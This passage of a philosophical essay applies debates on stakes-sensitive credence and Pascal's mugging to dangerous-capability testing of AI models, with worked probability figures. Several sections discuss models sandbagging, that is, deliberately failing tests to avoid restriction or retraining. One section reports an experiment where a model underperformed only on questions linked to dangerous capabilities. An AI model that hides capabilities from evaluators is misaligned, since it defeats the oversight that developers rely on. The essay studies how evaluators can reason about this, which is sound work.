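| Clear-cut opinions praised | 50.8 | 3.2 | 78.0 |
| No special instructions | 34.8 | 5.1 | 58.0 |
| Reward for complete accuracy | 27.4 | 18.3 | 90.8 |

After the same first glimpse, the people with most to gain from accuracy were about half as confident as those who wanted to seem decisive. They then looked far more often and ended up the most confident of the three groups, though not significantly more confident than those who wanted to seem decisive.

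These are self-reports. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, points out that the stakes may affect how sure people say they are even if they don't affect what people believe. Someone who has just heard that decisive people are clever also has an obvious reason to sound decisive. Gao accepts that self-reports are fallible but considers them reasonable evidence. Even if she is right, the experiment measures how confident people are, which doesn't establish how confident they should be.

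In the later paper, on whether credence should be sensitive to practical factors, Gao takes up that question by weighing benefits and drawbacks. She grants for the sake of argument that credences based only on evidence would be somewhat more accurate. But she argues that ordinary people are bad at probability and would have to monitor themselves constantly to keep their worries out of their judgements. Automatic caution takes no effort, and it makes them double-check when a mistake could be fatal. In her example, a shopper who has tasted a sandwich is 80% confident that it contains no peanuts if her guest merely dislikes them, but 70% confident if the guest is seriously allergic. Gao concludes that people are, on balance, better off with credences that respond to the stakes.

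To apply this to the fifty failures, we need to know how much the stakes should change the credence. Gao deliberately leaves this vague, but *Credal Pragmatism* suggests that people give evidence less weight when caution matters. We could model that by replacing the miss rate with its square root, which halves the weight of the evidence on a logarithmic scale. With a miss rate of 28%, the credence that the model can attack the grid would then be 18.5%, while the credence for the game would stay at 10.7%.

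Capable models fail the test 28% of the time whether the stakes are harmless or catastrophic. Unreliability is a reason to give evidence less weight, but high stakes are not.

Stakes-sensitivity of this kind is also a poor precaution, because it lowers credence in a danger when that danger is likely. In Gao's account, high stakes move a credence towards 50% from either side. If testers had strong evidence of danger and were 80% confident that a model could attack the grid, the enormous stakes would make them less confident.

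Gao's strongest point, that purism is too hard for ordinary people, applies less to testers. She distinguishes lay investors, whose hunches benefit from some automatic caution, from professionals who rely on objective data and forecasting tools. A team that publishes miss rates and runs simulations is more like the professionals. Her argument applies more to a manager who skims the results ten minutes before a meeting and has to go by feeling.

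Hu (2023), in *Credal Encroachment in a Two-stage Model*, also argues that stakes can affect credence, because they do so in a plausible model of how people form credences. If the process has separate stages, stakes could affect an early one, such as deciding which possibilities to consider. Gao attributes a related idea to Clarke, Greco and Norby, who hold that people spread their credences over a set of possibilities that depends on their interests at the time.

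A tester might work like this too. When the test is about a board game, it doesn't occur to her that the model could be sandbagging, so she sets *s* at 0 and arrives at 7.9%. When the test is about the power grid, she thinks of it at once, sets *s* at 10% and arrives at 10.7%. Overlooking remote possibilities is often a sensible way to save time. But her credences differ because she didn't consider sandbagging in the board game test. If a colleague mentions the possibility, and she has no reason to think it less likely there, she should raise that credence to 10.7% as well.

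### Learning the stakes and being swayed by them

The same two values of *s*, 0 for the game and 10% for the attack, could be correct for a better reason. A developer is likely to restrict a model that shows skill at attacking power grids, or to train the skill away, but is unlikely to do either because a model plays a board game well. If the model can predict this and acts to avoid being restricted, it has a motive to fail the attack test but not the game test.

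A purist can accept the resulting credences of 7.9% and 10.7% because the stakes in this case are evidence about the model's motives. Schroeder defines pragmatic encroachment as an influence that practical factors have independently of their role as evidence, so this case is not an exception to purism.

There is some evidence that models behave this way. In Haroen and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.6 had a goal to conceal and held back only on questions with a note linking them to dangerous capabilities.

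Armendt uses an example to separate the influence of evidence on belief from the influence of stakes. John idly considers the chance of a storm as he leaves home without an umbrella. Then he learns that his sister is out at sea in a small sailboat, and the chance of a storm starts to seem quite different. He may have changed his mind because of the new information, or he may have the same belief as before, whose strength depends on what he stands to lose. These look alike from the outside. But the news may be evidence of good weather, since his sister might have sailed only because the forecast was clear. If so, and he still becomes more confident that there will be a storm, his fear has moved him against his evidence.

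With the model, we can separate them by varying the real stakes independently of what the model thinks a high score would cost it. Suppose a criminal gang will black out a city if the model turns out to be good at the board game, and the model knows nothing about it. The stakes are catastrophic, but the model has no motive to lose. Or suppose the testers tell the model that they will erase its skill at the game if it wins. Now it has a motive to lose, though nobody else would be harmed by its winning. Keeping the assumed values of *s*, the credences are:

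| Real stakes | Model sees no cost in a high score | Model expects to lose by a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| Catastrophic | 7.9% | 10.7% |

The credence changes from left to right but not from top to bottom. An evaluator who gives a higher credence in the bottom row than in the top row is responding to the harm itself.

High stakes can also be evidence against a hidden skill, just as they were evidence of calm weather for John. The thought experiment assumes that testers try equally hard to elicit both skills, but real testers would surely work harder on the power grid than on the game. If their extra work cut ordinary elicitation failures from 20% to 10%, the miss rate for the attack would be 19% even with a 10% chance of sandbagging, and the credence would be 7.5%, slightly below the figure for the game. A developer may also have kept dangerous material out of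 the training data, which would lower the prior. An evaluator who ignores these effects and mentions the stakes only when they suggest concealment is using them as an excuse.

In *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, Armendt (2018) tends to think that the strength of a belief sometimes depends directly on the stakes, and that this is often irrational. He imagines a scholar who confidently tells a student where to find an example in a famous paper. A radio quiz then offers the scholar an overseas trip for answering the same question, and the answer suddenly seems less certain. Armendt suggests that if this is one lasting belief and not a change of mind, we could describe it by a set of fair betting odds, with the stakes determining which odds apply.

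His best candidates for cases where stakes reasonably change credence are beliefs about one's own choices. In an old story, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already written one of the two cities in an appointment book, based on reliable predictions. The better Aleppo looks to him, the more confident he can reasonably be that he will go there, although that also makes it more likely that Death will be waiting. Similarly, a developer who realises how much a cyberattack would cost may become more confident that it will add safeguards. This reasoning doesn't extend to whether the model can attack a power grid, because that doesn't depend on what the developer decides.

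### Pascal's mugging

A very large harm can change a conclusion without changing any credence. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fabulous reward. In the version in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), the mugger claims magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if he gives it a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth an average of 100 happy days, more than he expects to get from his wallet. If he always chooses the action with the highest expected value, he must hand over the wallet.

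According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the idea first appeared in a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Unlike Pascal's wager about God, the mugging doesn't involve infinite rewards. The wager rewards people for having a belief, whereas the stakes in Armendt's *Stakes and Beliefs* (2009) depend on whether the belief is true. The stakes also depend on this when testers misjudge what a model can do.

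In technical discussions, fanaticism is the principle that any chance, however small, of a good enough outcome is better than a certain good. Under a matching principle for harms, any chance of a bad enough outcome is worse than a certain loss. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, while Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that avoiding it also has unattractive consequences.

Pascal behaves like a purist throughout, because the size of the reward never makes him more confident that he will receive it. In Bostrom's dialogue, he gives the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. At one chance in a thousand, the offer of 100 livres is worth a tenth of a livre. If the chance of getting 20,000 is below one in 200,000,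 the larger offer is worth even less. A mugger therefore gains nothing by raising his offer if the probability of payment falls fast enough as the offer grows, but Pascal needs a reason to think that it always does.

An argument can still be Pascalian when its premises are realistic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub uses plausible claims about humanity's long-term future to talk a descendant of Pascal into buying him a pint. But caring about an unlikely outcome isn't enough to make someone's reasoning Pascalian, since people do this when they vote in an election they probably won't decide. A one-in-nine chance that a model can carry out a major attack is far higher than the probability in either example.

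### Three tests for a Pascalian argument

The purist's correction raises the credence after fifty failures from 0 to 10.7%. We can check whether fear is causing this correction by looking at whether it changes as the potential harm grows, how large it can get and how it responds to better evidence.

If we multiply the harm by a thousand and leave the model's motives unchanged, the credence should stay at 10.7%, and it does, because the formula contains only *p*, *s* and *e*. Shutting down every power grid on Earth would be much worse than shutting down one, but also much harder, so the prior for it should be lower. A fair comparison therefore keeps the attack and the skill it requires the same, and changes only what depends on the grid, such as a town's hospitals instead of its streetlights. The square-root model of Gao's view fails this test because it raises the credence to 18.5% based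 on the harm alone.

The correction also has a limit, since fifty failures on open-ended tasks can't raise the testers' credence above the 30% they started with. Pascal's mugger has no such limit, because he can always promise another quadrillion days. The square-root model keeps the correction within its limit, because giving evidence less weight can at most leave the credence at the prior.

Finally, better testing should shrink the correction, as it did in the earlier example, where training the model before the test lowered the credence from 10.7% to 2.5%. An evaluator who finds this disappointing and looks for a reason to stay at 10.7% wasn't basing that figure on the test's weaknesses. Under the square-root model, the better test lowers the credence for the attack only to 9.5%, nearly four times what the evidence supports.

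So the correction passes all three tests, provided that *p*, *s* and *e* come from evidence. The tests only show how the formula behaves, not whether someone chose its inputs out of fear.

An inflated prior is the hardest case to catch. If dread of a blackout leads the testers to start at 60% instead of 30%, their credence after the failures is 29.6%. This credence still passes the tests, because it will not change when they multiply the harm again, it will remain below the prior, and it will fall as testing improves. But being below the prior is little reassurance if fear has raised the prior. The tests work only if we also apply them to the prior, by asking whether the testers would have chosen the same related models for comparison if the skill had been a board game.

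Choosing *s* out of fear is easier to detect. Suppose a tester uses 10% for an attack on a shop and 50% for the same attack on a hospital, although the model receives identical instructions and can't tell which is the target. The credence rises from 10.7% to 20.5%, which is still below the prior, but only the harm has changed and not the model's motives. To justify the higher figure, the tester would need evidence that the model could tell the targets apart and was more likely to sandbag when the target was a hospital.

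### When the decision becomes fanatical

Even a sound credence can lead to a Pascalian decision. If safeguards cost 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold for using them is a credence of 5%. If someone values the loss at a million instead, the threshold falls to one in a million. With a prior of 30%, fifty failures would bring the credence below that threshold only if the test missed fewer than about one capable model in 430,000. Nobody could show that a test was that reliable. The developer would therefore apply the safeguards whatever the testers found, even though the size of the loss had not changed the credence.

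Purism about credence can't prevent this, just as it didn't stop Pascal from handing over his wallet. Part of the remedy is to estimate the loss more carefully. *L* should be the average loss from a capable model without safeguards, not the worst loss imaginable. If such a model has an even chance of causing a loss of 20 and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a million, the average is 11. Safeguards that cost 1 are then worth using if the developer's credence is above about 9%. At 10.7%, the developer would still use them, but better testing could now change that decision.

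A fanatic can reply that there is also some tiny chance of a loss of a trillion. The developer can fairly ask what evidence supports that chance, and whether it shrinks as the imagined loss grows. Strict safeguards could also lead to equally remote disasters, because they can stop defenders from using a model to find flaws in their own systems. If the developer counts such remote possibilities in *L*, it has to count them in *C* too, and their effect on the decision then depends on which of them is more likely.
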